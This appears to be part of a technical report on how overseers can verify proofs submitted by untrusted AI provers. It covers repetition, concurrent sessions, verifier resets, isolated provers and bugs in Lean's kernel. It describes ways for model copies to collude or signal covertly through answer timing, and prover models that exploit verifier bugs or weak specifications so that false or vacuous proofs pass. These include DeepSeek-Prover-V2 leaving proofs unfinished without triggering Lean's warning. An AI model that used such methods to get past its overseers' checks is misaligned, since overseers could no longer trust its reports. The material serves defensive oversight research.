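1. **Decide how much bad luck is tolerable.** Let p be the acceptable chance of even one lucky false acceptance over the system's lifetime. Here p is one in a million, or about 2^−20.
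2. **Count the attempts.** Include retries, discarded samples and every copy of the prover. A million attempts a day for ten years is 3.65 billion. Allowing a hundred times more for growth gives about 2^39.
3. **For live sessions, divide p by the number of attempts.** This gives ε = 2^−59.
4. **For one-message proofs, count hashes instead.** If the prover might compute 2^100 hashes over the ten years, a 20-bit puzzle leaves it with 2^80 tries. The round-by-round error then has to be at most 2^−100.
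5. **Share the error among the parts of the protocol.** If there are 16 places where the prover might get lucky, the union bound requires each to have an error 16 times smaller, or 2^−63 for live sessions and 2^−104 for one-message proofs.
6. **Convert the result into queries, using a proven value of δ.** At rate ½ and just under the Johnson radius, each query is worth about half a bit, so live sessions need about 126 queries and one-message proofs about 208.
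7. **Keep counting after deployment.** If attempts outrun the estimate, lower ε for the remaining ones. If the verifier accepts a claim that turns out to be false, stop and look for a flaw before blaming luck.

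## Many prover instances and simultaneous sessions

An overseer may run thousands of copies of one AI model at once, and the copies may cooperate. In some arguments this only gives them more attempts, but in others a prover can use one session to cheat in another.

### Repeating a protocol

If a protocol's soundness error is too large, the overseer can repeat the protocol and accept only if every run passes. With an error of ½ per run, forty runs in sequence reduce it to 2^−40. This works for both proofs and arguments, because each run starts with fresh randomness after the last one has ended. But forty sequential runs of a four-message protocol take 160 messages, so designers prefer to do the runs in parallel, which takes only four longer messages.

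For proofs with statistical soundness, parallel runs also shrink the error exponentially. For arguments they may not shrink it at all, as Mihir Bellare, Russell Impagliazzo and Moni Naor showed in 1997. Haitner (2009) explains their counterexample with locked safes, which stand for cryptographic commitments. A single run goes roughly like this:

1. The verifier locks a random bit b in a safe and gives the safe to the prover.
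2. The prover gives the verifier a different locked safe, containing a bit b′.
3. The verifier hands over the key to its safe.
4. The prover hands over the key to the safe it supplied. The verifier accepts if b′ = b.

If the statement is true, an honest prover has a secret that lets it see into the verifier's safe and copy the bit. If the statement is false, no such secret exists, so a prover with limited computing power has to choose b′ without seeing the bit and succeeds half the time.

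Now suppose the prover faces two verifiers at once, V₁ and V₂, with bits b₁ and b₂. It gives V₂'s safe to V₁ and V₁'s safe to V₂. When the keys arrive, it swaps those too. Each verifier accepts if b₁ = b₂, so both accept with probability ½ instead of ¼. The trick fails if the sessions run in sequence, because V₁ has finished before V₂'s safe exists.

The example extends to any fixed number k of runs. Each verifier now asks for k − 1 safes and accepts if the bits in them and its own bit add up to an even number. The cheating prover gives each verifier the safes of all the others, so all k verifiers accept whenever the total of their bits is even, which again has probability ½.

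In this version the messages get longer as k grows, and each protocol prevents repetition from reducing the error only for the number of repetitions it was built for. *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited* (Pietrzak and Wikström, 2012) removed that limitation by constructing a single eight-round argument whose error stays above a constant for every polynomial number of parallel runs.

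### When parallel runs do help

These counterexamples are artificial, and the arguments an overseer is most likely to use don't have the problem. Haitner's *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument* lists two important classes for which parallel repetition works: arguments with at most three messages, and public-coin arguments, in which the verifier sends only its random choices. The hash-tree argument has four messages, but it is public-coin because the verifier sends only a randomly chosen hash function and randomly chosen positions.

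The proof for public-coin arguments is another reduction. Suppose some prover B gets all k verifiers to accept a false statement far more often than it should. We can then build a prover A that cheats in a single run. A assigns the real verifier to one of the k positions at random and simulates the other verifiers itself. Each time the real verifier sends a challenge, A tries different challenges from the simulated verifiers. For each choice, it simulates the rest of the protocol many times to estimate how often all k verifiers would accept, then continues with a choice that makes this likely enough. The real verifier therefore accepts the false statement with high probability, which contradicts the soundness of a single run.

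To do this, A has to simulate the real verifier's future moves. This is easy if those moves are random coins, but in the safe protocol the real verifier's next move is to hand over a key that A doesn't have.

Haitner's solution is to change the verifier. In each round of an m-round protocol, the new verifier tosses a biased coin and, with probability 1/(2m), stops and accepts. This gives A some endings it can simulate without the real verifier's secrets, because the real verifier stops immediately in them. Haitner proves that, for most of the k places the real verifier could occupy, using only these endings hardly distorts A's estimates.

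The protocol with the safes has two rounds, so the verifier stops with probability ¼ in each. It has a 3/16 chance of stopping between handing over its safe and handing over the key. If even one verifier stops there, the cheating prover can't open the safes it passed on, and the verifiers still running reject. With 100 verifiers, the chance that none stops there is about one in a billion.

The modification may lower the probability that the verifier rejects a false statement from α to α/2, so an error of ½ can rise to ¾ before repetition starts to reduce it. Repetition also reduces the error more slowly than if the errors of the individual runs multiplied together. An overseer using hash trees doesn't need the modification and can check more positions instead. The modification matters more for arguments in which the verifier encrypts its questions.

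### Separate claims in separate sessions

Copies of an AI system will usually be proving different claims, and the overseer wants to avoid accepting any false claim. Swapping safes doesn't help the prover here, since each verifier still accepts with probability ½. The swap only makes the verifiers accept or reject together, and the bound kε from the last section holds however correlated the outcomes are.

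If the verifier has no secrets, a coordinated prover can't learn anything in one session that raises its chances in another. Micali and Reyzin's *Soundness in the Public-Key Model* explains why. A prover facing one verifier could simulate all the others, because it knows everything they know and can toss their coins itself. So if many simultaneous sessions gave the prover an advantage in one of them, it could get the same advantage with a single verifier. Simulating a million verifiers that take 2^20 steps each adds only about 2^40 steps, a tiny fraction of a 2^77-step budget.

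The definition therefore treats a thousand cooperating copies as one prover with their combined computing power. Using a fresh hash function in each session also limits what the copies can do with that power. Suppose they compute 2^77 hashes over about a million (2^20) sessions. If every session uses the same ideal 256-bit function, the chance of finding a collision is about 2^−102, and one collision could help in all of them. If each session has its own function, an even split leaves only 2^57 hashes for each. The chance of a collision in any session falls to about 2^−122, and a collision would help only in the session where it was found.

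Simultaneous sessions weaken the rule of suspending a prover after its first rejection. If a thousand sessions are open when the first rejection comes, the prover has already had a thousand chances, and the risk of accepting a false claim is up to 1,000ε instead of ε. The overseers can fix this by holding back each session's verdict until every overlapping session has finished, and discarding all of those verdicts if any session fails. A false claim then gets through only if the verifier accepts the first false claim the prover attempts, which brings the risk back to ε. However, the overseers wait longer for their answers, and one failed honest proof can force them to discard a whole batch.

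### Verifiers with secrets

The simulation argument fails if the verifier has a secret key that it uses in more than one session. Micali and Reyzin distinguish four kinds of soundness for this case, each stronger than the one before:

| Kind of soundness | What the cheating prover may do |
|---|---|
| One-time | Try each statement once |
| Sequential | Try the same statement repeatedly, one session at a time |
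| Concurrent | Keep many sessions open and interleave their messages |
| Resettable | Also return the verifier to an earlier state with the same randomness |

They separate the four with deliberately weakened protocols. In one, the verifier uses its secret key to compute a password for each statement, and the prover may begin by guessing it. If the guess is right, the verifier accepts immediately. Otherwise, it reveals the password and continues as normal. A prover can't guess the password on its first try, but if it gets a second try at the same statement, it can use the password revealed in the first.

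Another protocol is safe for one session at a time but not for several at once. The verifier signs any message the prover sends, then replies with a random message and accepts if the prover can return a signature on it. The prover can open a second session, submit the random message there, and get the verifier to sign it.

These protocols are contrived, but a similar leak can occur in arguments that encrypt the verifier's questions. If the verifier reuses the same hidden questions across many sessions, a prover can alter one part of an otherwise honest answer and see whether the verifier still accepts. Each verdict reveals up to one bit about the questions. A few hundred sessions might be enough to reveal a 256-bit secret, and copies of a model could divide the work. The overseer should use new questions for each session or hide the verdicts from the prover.

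Proofs about repeated sessions are also easy to get wrong. Micali and Reyzin claimed that a four-round protocol had sequential soundness. About ten years later, Alessandra Scafuro and Ivan Visconti found difficulties in the proof, and Micali and Reyzin retracted the claim, saying that the theorem isn't known to be true.

### Resetting the verifier

The ordinary hash-tree argument is concurrently sound, but a prover that can reset the verifier can defeat it. The prover sends any root label, sees which positions the verifier asks for, and resets the verifier to just before it received the label. The prover then builds a new tree whose values at those positions pass the check. The verifier reuses its randomness, so it asks for the same positions and accepts.

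This could happen by accident, for example if an engineer restores a verifier from a snapshot after a crash, or starts a hundred verifiers from one saved image that includes the state of the random number generator. In the second case the prover doesn't need a reset, because it can learn the positions from one verifier and use them against another.

Boaz Barak, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Yehuda Lindell studied resets in 2001. For public-coin protocols with a constant number of rounds, they have the verifier compute each challenge by applying a pseudorandom function with a secret key to the conversation so far. Without the key, nobody can efficiently distinguish the function's outputs from random ones, so if the prover changes its root label, the positions change unpredictably. *On the Composition of Public-Coin Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (Pass, Tseng and Wikström, 2011) shows that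 any public-coin protocol achieves a form of resettable soundness this way if it is repeated enough times in parallel.

The prover can still reset the verifier to get another try. This is like grinding, except that the prover can't do it privately because it doesn't know the key. A million resets with ε = 2^−40 give it about a one in a million chance of success. The verifier also chooses the same hash function after a reset, because it makes that choice before the prover has sent anything. This gives the prover more time to look for a collision than the session's deadline was meant to allow. It is better for restarted verifiers to draw new randomness and abandon their unfinished sessions.

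### Relayed proofs and labels

Someone who knows little about chess can play two grandmasters by post and do surprisingly well by relaying each one's moves to the other. A prover can relay another prover's proof in the same way. This is harmless if the overseers care only whether the statement is true, because it is true whoever proved it. It is a problem if they also take an accepted proof as evidence of something more, such as which AI system did the work or that two systems did it independently.

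The usual defence is to include a label with the session number, the statement and the names of the parties in every commitment and hash. In the safe protocol, V₁ would reject any safe without its own session's label. If the prover can't alter the label on a locked safe, it can't use V₂'s safe, and its chance of passing both runs falls to ¼. In the random-oracle model, hashing a different label in each session effectively gives each session its own oracle.

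But labels don't stop a middleman from relaying an entire session, including its label. The honest prover has to check that the label names the verifier it means to talk to, and the verifier needs a way to authenticate the prover, such as a signature.

Labels deal with one kind of interference, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Universal composability, which Ran Canetti introduced in 2001, is a standard meant to cover them all. It compares the real protocol with an ideal version in which a trusted party checks the prover's evidence and tells the verifier the result. The protocol meets the standard if no efficient program, called the environment, can distinguish the two versions. The environment represents everything outside the protocol. It chooses the inputs, sees the outputs and can run any other protocols at the same time. By a composition theorem, a larger system that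 is secure with the ideal version stays secure with the real one, however many copies are running.

Universal composability is a demanding standard. The security proof can't rewind the environment, so it can't use the hash-tree argument's collision finder, though it can still use the analysis with a random oracle. Many tasks also need some trusted setup to meet the standard. If an overseer runs a public-coin argument and only wants to reject false statements, the simulation argument already covers simultaneous sessions. Universal composability is more useful when the argument also has to hide something or is part of a complicated system.

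### Provers who cannot communicate

If the overseers can prevent copies from cooperating, using two provers can be better than using one. Michael Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson showed in 1988 that separating the provers can replace a hardness assumption.

Suppose a PCP check reads three positions in a proof string and, when the statement is false, fails at least half the time, whatever the string. The verifier asks prover A for the values at all three positions and prover B for the value at one of them, chosen at random. It accepts if A's values pass the check and B's value matches A's.

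B sees only one position and doesn't know what A was asked, so its answers form a fixed string, as if it had committed to one with a hash tree. That string fails the check at least half the time, and A then has to change at least one value to pass. B was asked about a changed position with probability at least ⅓, so the verifier catches the provers at least one time in six. Running the protocol 153 times in sequence brings the error below 2^−40.

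Unlimited computing power doesn't help the provers, because each lacks information the other has. The verifier still reads only a few values, even for statements in NP. The obstacle to short, statistically sound proofs for all of NP applies to a single prover, which sees every question.

### Correlated answers

There is an intermediate possibility between having no contact and being able to send messages. In one game, a referee sends each of two players a random bit, and each replies with a bit. If both received a 1, they win by giving different replies; otherwise, they win by giving the same reply. Players who always answer 0 win three times out of four, and separated players can't do better, even if they planned together and share a list of random numbers.

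Suppose a device gives the first player a fair coin toss, and gives the second the same bit, or the opposite bit if both questions were 1. The players win every time. But each player's reply alone is a fair coin toss, whatever the other was asked, so they can't use the device to send a message. Such a strategy is called no-signalling. Players who share entangled quantum particles can win about 85% of the time, and *Delegation for Bounded Space* (Kalai, Raz and Rothblum) explains that the idea of no-signalling strategies came from quantum entanglement.

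No-signalling strategies matter even when there is only one prover and no quantum computer. A natural way to turn a multi-prover proof into an argument is to encrypt each prover's question under a different key and send all the questions to a single prover, which computes the answers without reading the questions. The encryption ensures that no answer depends noticeably on another prover's question. But the prover handles all the questions together, so it might still correlate the answers in ways that separated provers couldn't. The argument is therefore safe only if the original proof is sound against no-signalling strategies.

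*How to Delegate Computations* (Kalai, Raz and Rothblum, 2013) constructs proofs with this stronger property and uses them to obtain a one-round argument for any deterministic computation. The verifier's work is nearly proportional to the length of the input and barely grows with the number of steps. Encryption replaces the separation between the provers, so the argument again needs a hardness assumption. It assumes that even attackers running in somewhat more than polynomial time can't break a scheme for looking up a database entry without revealing which one.

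### Can copies of one model count as separate?

Two copies of a model can serve as separate provers, even though they have the same weights and each can predict very well how the other would answer any given question. The theorem already allows provers to meet beforehand, agree on a complete strategy and share as many random numbers as they like, and having the same weights is like having made a very detailed agreement of this kind. The theorem requires only that neither prover learns the other's questions before answering.

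Shared weights are a much bigger problem for proposals that treat agreement itself as evidence. In *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, Negozio (2025) suggests that several isolated superintelligent systems judge each other's proofs of alignment, with the largest consistently agreeing group deciding what is correct. The proposal expects isolated liars to tell different lies, like students who invent a flat tyre and are asked separately which one it was. It assumes that the systems differ significantly but leaves open how to make them differ. It also limits each system's memory so that it can't simulate the others and copy their verdicts. But copies of the same model might well tell the same lie, and each could predict the others' verdicts from its own without simulating them.

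The two-prover protocol relies on the verifier's secret random questions for what Negozio hopes to get from diversity. The protocol fails only if the copies communicate, but very little communication is enough. If A knows which of its three positions B was asked about, it can give B's value there and make up the other two. The last four binary digits of B's position are usually enough to identify it among the three. B could send them by delaying its answer by one of sixteen amounts, if A can observe the delay. Because the copies share weights, they can probably arrive at the same code without discussing it.

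Isolation also fails if both copies can write to the same disk or reach the same server, because they can then leave each other messages.

The provers only have to be isolated from the first question to the last answer. They can work together for months on the computation and the PCP string, provided they finish before the questions arrive. After that, an honest prover only has to look up a few values. The overseers could put verifiers on opposite sides of the Earth, send both sets of questions at the same moment and require the answers within 40 milliseconds. Light takes about 42 milliseconds to cover that distance in a straight line, so no message about one prover's question could reach the other in time, whatever hardware they had. The verifiers must agree on the questions in advance and keep them secret, and each run needs a new set. Overseers who can't arrange this kind of isolation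 should treat all the copies as a single prover and use a hash tree.

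## Flaws in the verifier program and its protocol

A soundness theorem is about an abstract verifier that makes no mistakes, but the prover interacts with a program that people or AI systems wrote, running on a real machine. Wherever that program differs from the verifier in the theorem, a prover may get a false statement accepted without finding a collision or getting lucky.

### Between the theorem and the machine

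The two can differ at five levels:

1. The written protocol may be unsound. For example, a designer who applies the Fiat–Shamir transform might forget to include the statement in the hash. The challenges then stay the same when the statement changes, so a prover can finish the proof first and look for a false statement that fits it.
2. The encoding may be incomplete. Most argument systems translate a computation into equations and prove only that the equations have a solution. If an equation is missing, they may have a solution even though the claim about the computation is false.
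3. The code may not follow the protocol, like the verifier for greatest common divisors that stored its numbers in 32 bits.
4. The compiler, or the runtime software underneath the program, may make correct code misbehave.
5. The hardware may fail. A weak random number generator makes the challenges predictable, and a memory error could flip the one bit that records the verdict.

Errors in a written protocol can survive for years, even when experts examine it. From 2016 to 2018, the cryptocurrency Zcash used a proof system whose published setup procedure released some values it should have left out. Anyone who noticed the error could have used those values to forge proofs and create coins from nothing.

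A missing equation is easy to overlook. Suppose an AI system has to prove that a program made fewer than 16 network connections. The equations use arithmetic modulo a large prime, which has no direct way to express "fewer than", so the designer makes the prover write the number of connections in binary:

x = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃.

Each digit must be 0 or 1, and the equation b(b − 1) = 0 enforces this. Suppose the designer forgets this equation for b₃. If the program really made 100 connections, the prover can set b₀ = b₁ = 0, b₂ = 1 and b₃ = 12, because 4 + 96 = 100. The remaining equations all hold, so the prover can follow the protocol honestly from then on, and the verifier accepts. The missing equation would have ruled out b₃ = 12, because 12 × 11 is not 0.

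Tests with honest provers won't reveal the mistake, because every true statement still passes. To find it, someone has to look for a false statement that also passes. In 2019, the developers of Tornado Cash, a service for making private payments, found that a library they used computed a hash without adding the equation that tied the result to its inputs. Anyone could have used this to withdraw other people's money.

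### A sound protocol and a real hash function

A protocol can also fail even when its code is correct. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) attacked a popular argument based on the protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. The one-message version of this argument is sound if the hash function is a random oracle. They showed that for any real hash function, there is a version of the argument in which a prover can get a false statement accepted. The protocols previously known to fail in this way were designed to fail.

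In simplified form, the idea is as follows. Suppose a program outputs two numbers, y₁ and y₂, and the prover claims that both are 0 for some secret input. The prover commits to the input. Instead of checking the two outputs separately, the verifier draws a random number r and checks that

y₁ + r × y₂ = 0.

If either output isn't 0, at most one value of r satisfies this equation, so a false claim almost always fails. But after the Fiat–Shamir transform, r is the hash of the prover's commitment. A dishonest prover can write a program that computes the commitment to its own input, hashes it to get r, and outputs −r and 1. The check then passes for every input, because −r + r × 1 = 0. The claim is false, since the second output is always 1, but the prover doesn't have to cheat in the rest of the proof.

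This attack is possible because a real hash function is a short program that a larger program can include. It doesn't exist in the random oracle model, because a random oracle has no code. A proof in that model therefore covers provers that call the hash function as a black box, but not statements that contain the hash function. The cryptographer Matthew Green warns in *How to prove false statements? (Part 2)* (2025) that such idealised models can make people confident in schemes that are totally insecure in practice.

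In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Bruce Schneier calls the paper exciting in theory but doesn't expect it to lead to attacks on real systems, because the situations are "still highly contrived". This is reassuring for programs that people write for ordinary purposes, but less so for an AI prover, which could contrive the situation itself if the overseers let it write the program and then prove what the program outputs.

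Khovratovich and colleagues also showed that for any program and any desired output, they can build a second program that computes the same function, along with a proof, which the verifier accepts, that this second program gives the desired output. The second program answers every test correctly, so overseers could detect the trick only by examining its code.

Fixing the program in advance helps, although some versions of the attack use a program that doesn't depend on the hash function. These versions need either a very deep computation or extra assumptions. Keeping the protocol interactive is a better defence against all of these attacks, because no program can compute a challenge that the verifier hasn't drawn yet.

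### Flaws that AI systems find in cryptographic code

Anthropic distinguishes Mythos Preview's mathematical attacks, such as the one on HAWK, from the implementation errors the model had already found in cryptographic libraries. Unlike HAWK, these libraries are widely used.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports weaknesses in cryptography libraries' code for TLS, which protects web traffic; SSH, which protects remote logins; and AES-GCM, a common way of using AES. The flaws would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt messages, for example. The team withheld the details because most of the flaws had no patch yet. eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that one flaw, since patched, could have let an attacker forge certificates in wolfSSL, a library used in billions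 of devices.

Certificate checking is the closest of these examples to an argument. A program checks evidence from an untrusted party and accepts or rejects a claim about that party's identity. If the program has a suitable bug, an attacker can get a false claim accepted without breaking the signature scheme.

Most of the flaws the model reports seem to be real. Outside firms and Anthropic researchers reviewed 1,752 findings in all kinds of open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. eWeek reports that they judged 90.6% to be valid and confirmed the severity of 62.4%. Searching is also fairly cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The attack on HAWK cost five times as much.

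A flaw in a verifier is usually a logic bug, which Carlini and colleagues define as a gap between what the code does and what its specification or security model requires. Older bug-finding tools run a program on millions of random inputs and check for crashes. They tend to miss logic bugs, because a verifier that accepts a false proof doesn't crash. Mythos Preview could reliably distinguish what code was meant to do from what it did, which is the skill a dishonest prover would need.

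### AI provers and Lean

The best-documented failures of a proof-checking program involve the proof assistant Lean, whose kernel makes the final check on each proof. This check does not depend on chance or hardness assumptions, so if Lean accepts a proof of a false statement, its software or its logic has a flaw.

The first case came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs. Rute (2025) explained in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that at least three of the model's solutions to competition problems exploited a bug in the part of Lean that processes a proof before it reaches the kernel. A combination of commands left the proof unfinished without triggering the usual warning. The kernel never checked the proof, and Lean didn't record the theorem. DeepSeek's team apparently relied on Lean's messages and didn't check afterwards that the theorem existed.

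Three solutions aren't many, and we don't need to assume the model was trying to deceive anyone. A model rewarded when no error appears will tend to learn whatever stops errors from appearing.

On 22 July 2026, a release notice from Lean (2026) announced a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could use the bug to prove any statement, but only with a malicious proof that ran its own code in the same process as the kernel, and an attacker who could do that already had cruder ways to cheat.

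Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) explains that the kernel skipped a check on one part of a complicated kind of definition and so accepted a malformed expression. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, from which every statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after he reported the bug.

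This bug got past comparator, the strictest check the developers recommended. Comparator builds an untrusted proof in a sandbox, exports it as plain data, and checks it outside the sandbox against a trusted copy of the statement. At the time, comparator used only the official kernel, so it had the same flaw.

The false disproof also got past nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. Nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but it had a different one until the week before. The disproof contained an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted, placed where Lean's kernel didn't check. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

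According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar used the bug deliberately to help launch his company, which uses a different checker. He wasn't the victim of a dishonest AI system. The episode is therefore evidence of what a person with AI help can do to two verifiers at once, but only indirect evidence of what an AI prover would do unprompted.

In August, the notes for Lean 4.33.0 listed five soundness bugs in the kernel and a possible sixth, including the two from July. Two of the five affected users of comparator. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean displaying its usual check marks beside a nonsensical proof. The company found the fault, which was in a low-level function for cutting up text, while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

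### Smaller and verified verifiers

One remedy is to keep the verifier small enough for a careful person to read in full. A few lines are enough to check a greatest common divisor, but verifiers grow as useful features are added. Kumar's example exploited nested inductive types, one of the most complicated features in Lean's kernel. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post responding to the false disproof, notes that many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too.

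The overseers also have to trust more than the program that makes the final decision. The Lean guide to validating proofs classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends comparator for high-risk cases. Even then, the user has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator's own code, the sandbox and the trusted copy of the statement. Sandboxes have flaws too. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a memory error in software that isolates virtual machines, although it couldn't turn the error into a working attack.

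Argument systems avoid some of these flaws because the prover sends only data, whereas a Lean proof can run arbitrary code while Lean builds it. But argument systems need a program that translates the claim into equations. This program is often much bigger than the verifier, and a mistake in it can be just as bad.

A more ambitious remedy is to prove mathematically that the verifier's code meets its specification. Such a proof rules out every departure from the specification, including those that only a superintelligence would notice, whereas testing finds only the flaws that somebody thought to test for. Kumar's company uses a checker verified in this way, called Candle, which he helped to write.

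A proof that a verifier is correct has to cover all of the verifier's code. In the lean4lean project, volunteers are writing a kernel for Lean and verifying it in Lean. They haven't yet formalised nested inductive types, and they had ported the code for those types from the official kernel, including its bug.

The software that a verified program runs on can also have bugs. *Who watches the watchers* describes a memory error in Lean's runtime that a small malicious file could trigger through a formally verified ZIP program. The error affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026.

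The verification tools can also be wrong. Engineers use the program cvc5 to check that the equations in a proof system capture the intended computation. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* reports a misplaced overflow check that could have invalidated this kind of verification. TBTL found the bug while testing its own verifier, and fixed it.

### Several independent checkers

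If the overseers require several checkers to accept a proof, a flaw in one does no harm unless the same proof also exploits flaws in all the others. A disagreement between checkers also alerts the overseers to a flaw in at least one of them.

Kumar's example shows that two checkers may not be enough, but it doesn't show that the approach is useless. De Moura points out that the disproof needed two distinct bugs, and that an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected it. Lean's *Comparator* can now run nanoda alongside the official kernel.

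Lean's developers have since turned the bug into a permanent test, and Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* gives the results for 19 programs. Fifteen reject the bad proof, two accept it, one crashes, and one gives no verdict. The two that accept it are an old version of the official kernel and a program that reads the file without checking it.

Fifteen rejections are weaker evidence than they would be if the checkers were independent. Names such as "sokonanoda" and "nanobruijn" suggest that some of these checkers borrow from nanoda, and a checker can inherit bugs along with the code, as lean4lean did. Checkers that share no code may still implement the same specification, and so share its flaws. Two perfect implementations of Zcash's original proof system would have accepted the same forgeries.

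### Auditing by the defender

The overseers can use AI systems to search for flaws before a dishonest prover does. Success is easy to recognise, because they can give the auditing system a statement they know to be false, such as 0 = 1, and ask for a proof that the verifier accepts. If it produces one, there is a flaw, and nobody has to trust the auditor's explanation. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues say they have no near-perfect way to confirm logic bugs in ordinary software.

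If the auditor finds nothing, the result is harder to interpret. The auditor may be less capable than the prover, or it may be dishonest and keep the flaw for later, just as it might conceal a break of the hash function. Rewarding a model for fooling verifiers also trains it to fool them, so overseers should probably keep the auditing model separate from the prover. A repair also protects only the people who install it, so users of a week-old version of nanoda could still have been exposed to a flaw that had since been fixed.

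Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, since defenders can fix bugs before they release code, but they expect the transition to be difficult. At the time of their report, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. A verifier is easier to maintain than the world's software because the overseers can refuse to use it until they have fixed every known flaw.

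### Whether flaws dominate the risk

Two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas, disagree about how much protection all this gives. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, they bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result would pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before someone found the flaw. Max bets that one will, because AI companies are training models to write Lean proofs and he thinks models trained this way consistently learn to cheat. He adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI was looking for all the soundness bugs it has reported to Lean's developers, or found some because a model was cheating.

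Thomas expects more soundness bugs, and expects AI systems to exploit them, but he thinks experts would catch the result quickly. Exploits tend to be brittle. For example, if someone writes the malformed definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Experts can also load the exported proof safely and examine it in many other ways.

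Thomas may well win, but that would only partly reassure an overseer, because a disproof of the Collatz conjecture makes every expert suspicious. A claim that a routine software update passed its tests doesn't raise that suspicion, and if an AI system makes ten thousand such claims a day, no expert will spend 48 hours on any of them. The overseers would have to run Thomas's extra checks automatically on every proof.

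The best reply to Max is that a verifier, unlike most software, doesn't have to keep changing. Suppose a verifier starts with ten exploitable flaws and auditors find half of the remaining ones each month. If developers change the program only to fix flaws, the expected number left after a year is about 0.002. If they also introduce one new flaw a month, the expected number never falls below about one. Lean is closer to the second case, since version 4.33.0 alone contained 208 changes, though most were outside the kernel.

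The calculation applies only to flaws that the auditors can find. A much more capable prover might find others, and no amount of auditing by weaker systems would reduce their number. The same problem arises with hardness assumptions, and nobody knows how to prove, for example, that SHA-256 resists collisions. People can, however, prove that a few hundred lines of code meet a specification, so a verifier program need not rely on auditing alone.

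For the systems in use today, I think flaws in the verifier and its protocol are a much larger risk than a broken hash function. AI systems and the people using them have found several soundness bugs in Lean within a few months, but no faster way to find collisions in SHA-256. A broken hash function could eventually become the larger risk if the overseers use a small verifier, freeze it, formally verify it and run it alongside an independent one. They would have to do the same for the program that produces the equations, which is likely to be most of the work.

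## When the formal statement is not what the overseer cares about

If the hardness assumption holds, the prover never gets lucky and the verifier program is correct, then every statement the verifier accepts is true. The overseers can still be misled, because they want to know something about the world and the verifier only checks a formal statement that somebody wrote to represent it. The difference between the two is called the specification gap.

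Soundness only protects against proofs of false statements, so it can't close the gap between the formal statement and what the overseers care about. A prover can exploit this gap by following the protocol honestly and proving a true statement that is less useful than the overseers think. Longer hashes and a smaller soundness error don't prevent this.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

An overseer asks an AI system for a program that sorts lists of numbers and a proof that the program's output is always in order. The system delivers a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two numbers out of order, so the statement is true and the proof takes one line.

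The overseer can add requirements, but it takes a few attempts to get them right. The table shows what a program could still return for the input [3, 1, 3]:

| Requirement on the output | Output that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| In order | [ ] |
| In order and as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| The same, and containing the same set of values | [1, 1, 3] |
| In order, with each value appearing as often as in the input | [1, 3, 3] |

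Only the last row describes sorting. Even then, if the statement covers only what the program returns when it finishes, a program that runs forever satisfies it. So does a program that sorts the list correctly and also sends a copy to another computer.

The first three rows fail because the statement is too weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. The task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification accepts any non-negative number, so a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] meets it.

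A statement can also be mistranslated. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives faulty Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (such as the interval from 0 to 1) reaches a maximum. One version omits the requirement that the set be nonempty, which makes the theorem false. In another, the conclusion is only that for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as large as at y, which is trivially true because x can be y. The false version will probably just waste an honest prover's effort, since nobody can prove it. The trivial version is more dangerous because the verifier will accept a proof of it.

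Even a careful reader of the formal statement can miss some mistranslations. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026), an AI system translated the claim that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation follows the wording closely, but Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition and doesn't contain the identity. One of two AI judges and one of three human reviewers gave this translation ten out of ten.

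Finally, the statement may be true of a model of the world that leaves something out. Wiggers and Hoyland explain in *Building Confidence in Cryptographic Protocols* that a proof guarantees its conclusion only if its assumptions are right. A proof about the sorting program normally treats it as a function that turns one list into another. On a real machine, the program also takes time, uses electricity, and gives off heat and radio waves, all of which could reveal something about the list.

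### Why a capable prover makes the gap worse

Weak specifications often do little harm when people write the programs, because a programmer asked to sort a list knows what the customer wants. A prover trained to get proofs accepted has a reason to look for the easiest program that satisfies the statement. If the statement only requires the output to be sorted, that program can simply return an empty list. A hostile prover may look for the most harmful program instead. Suppose that one in a billion programs that satisfy a statement does something harmful. A programmer who isn't trying to do harm is very unlikely to write one of them, but a prover that can search billions of programs can find one.

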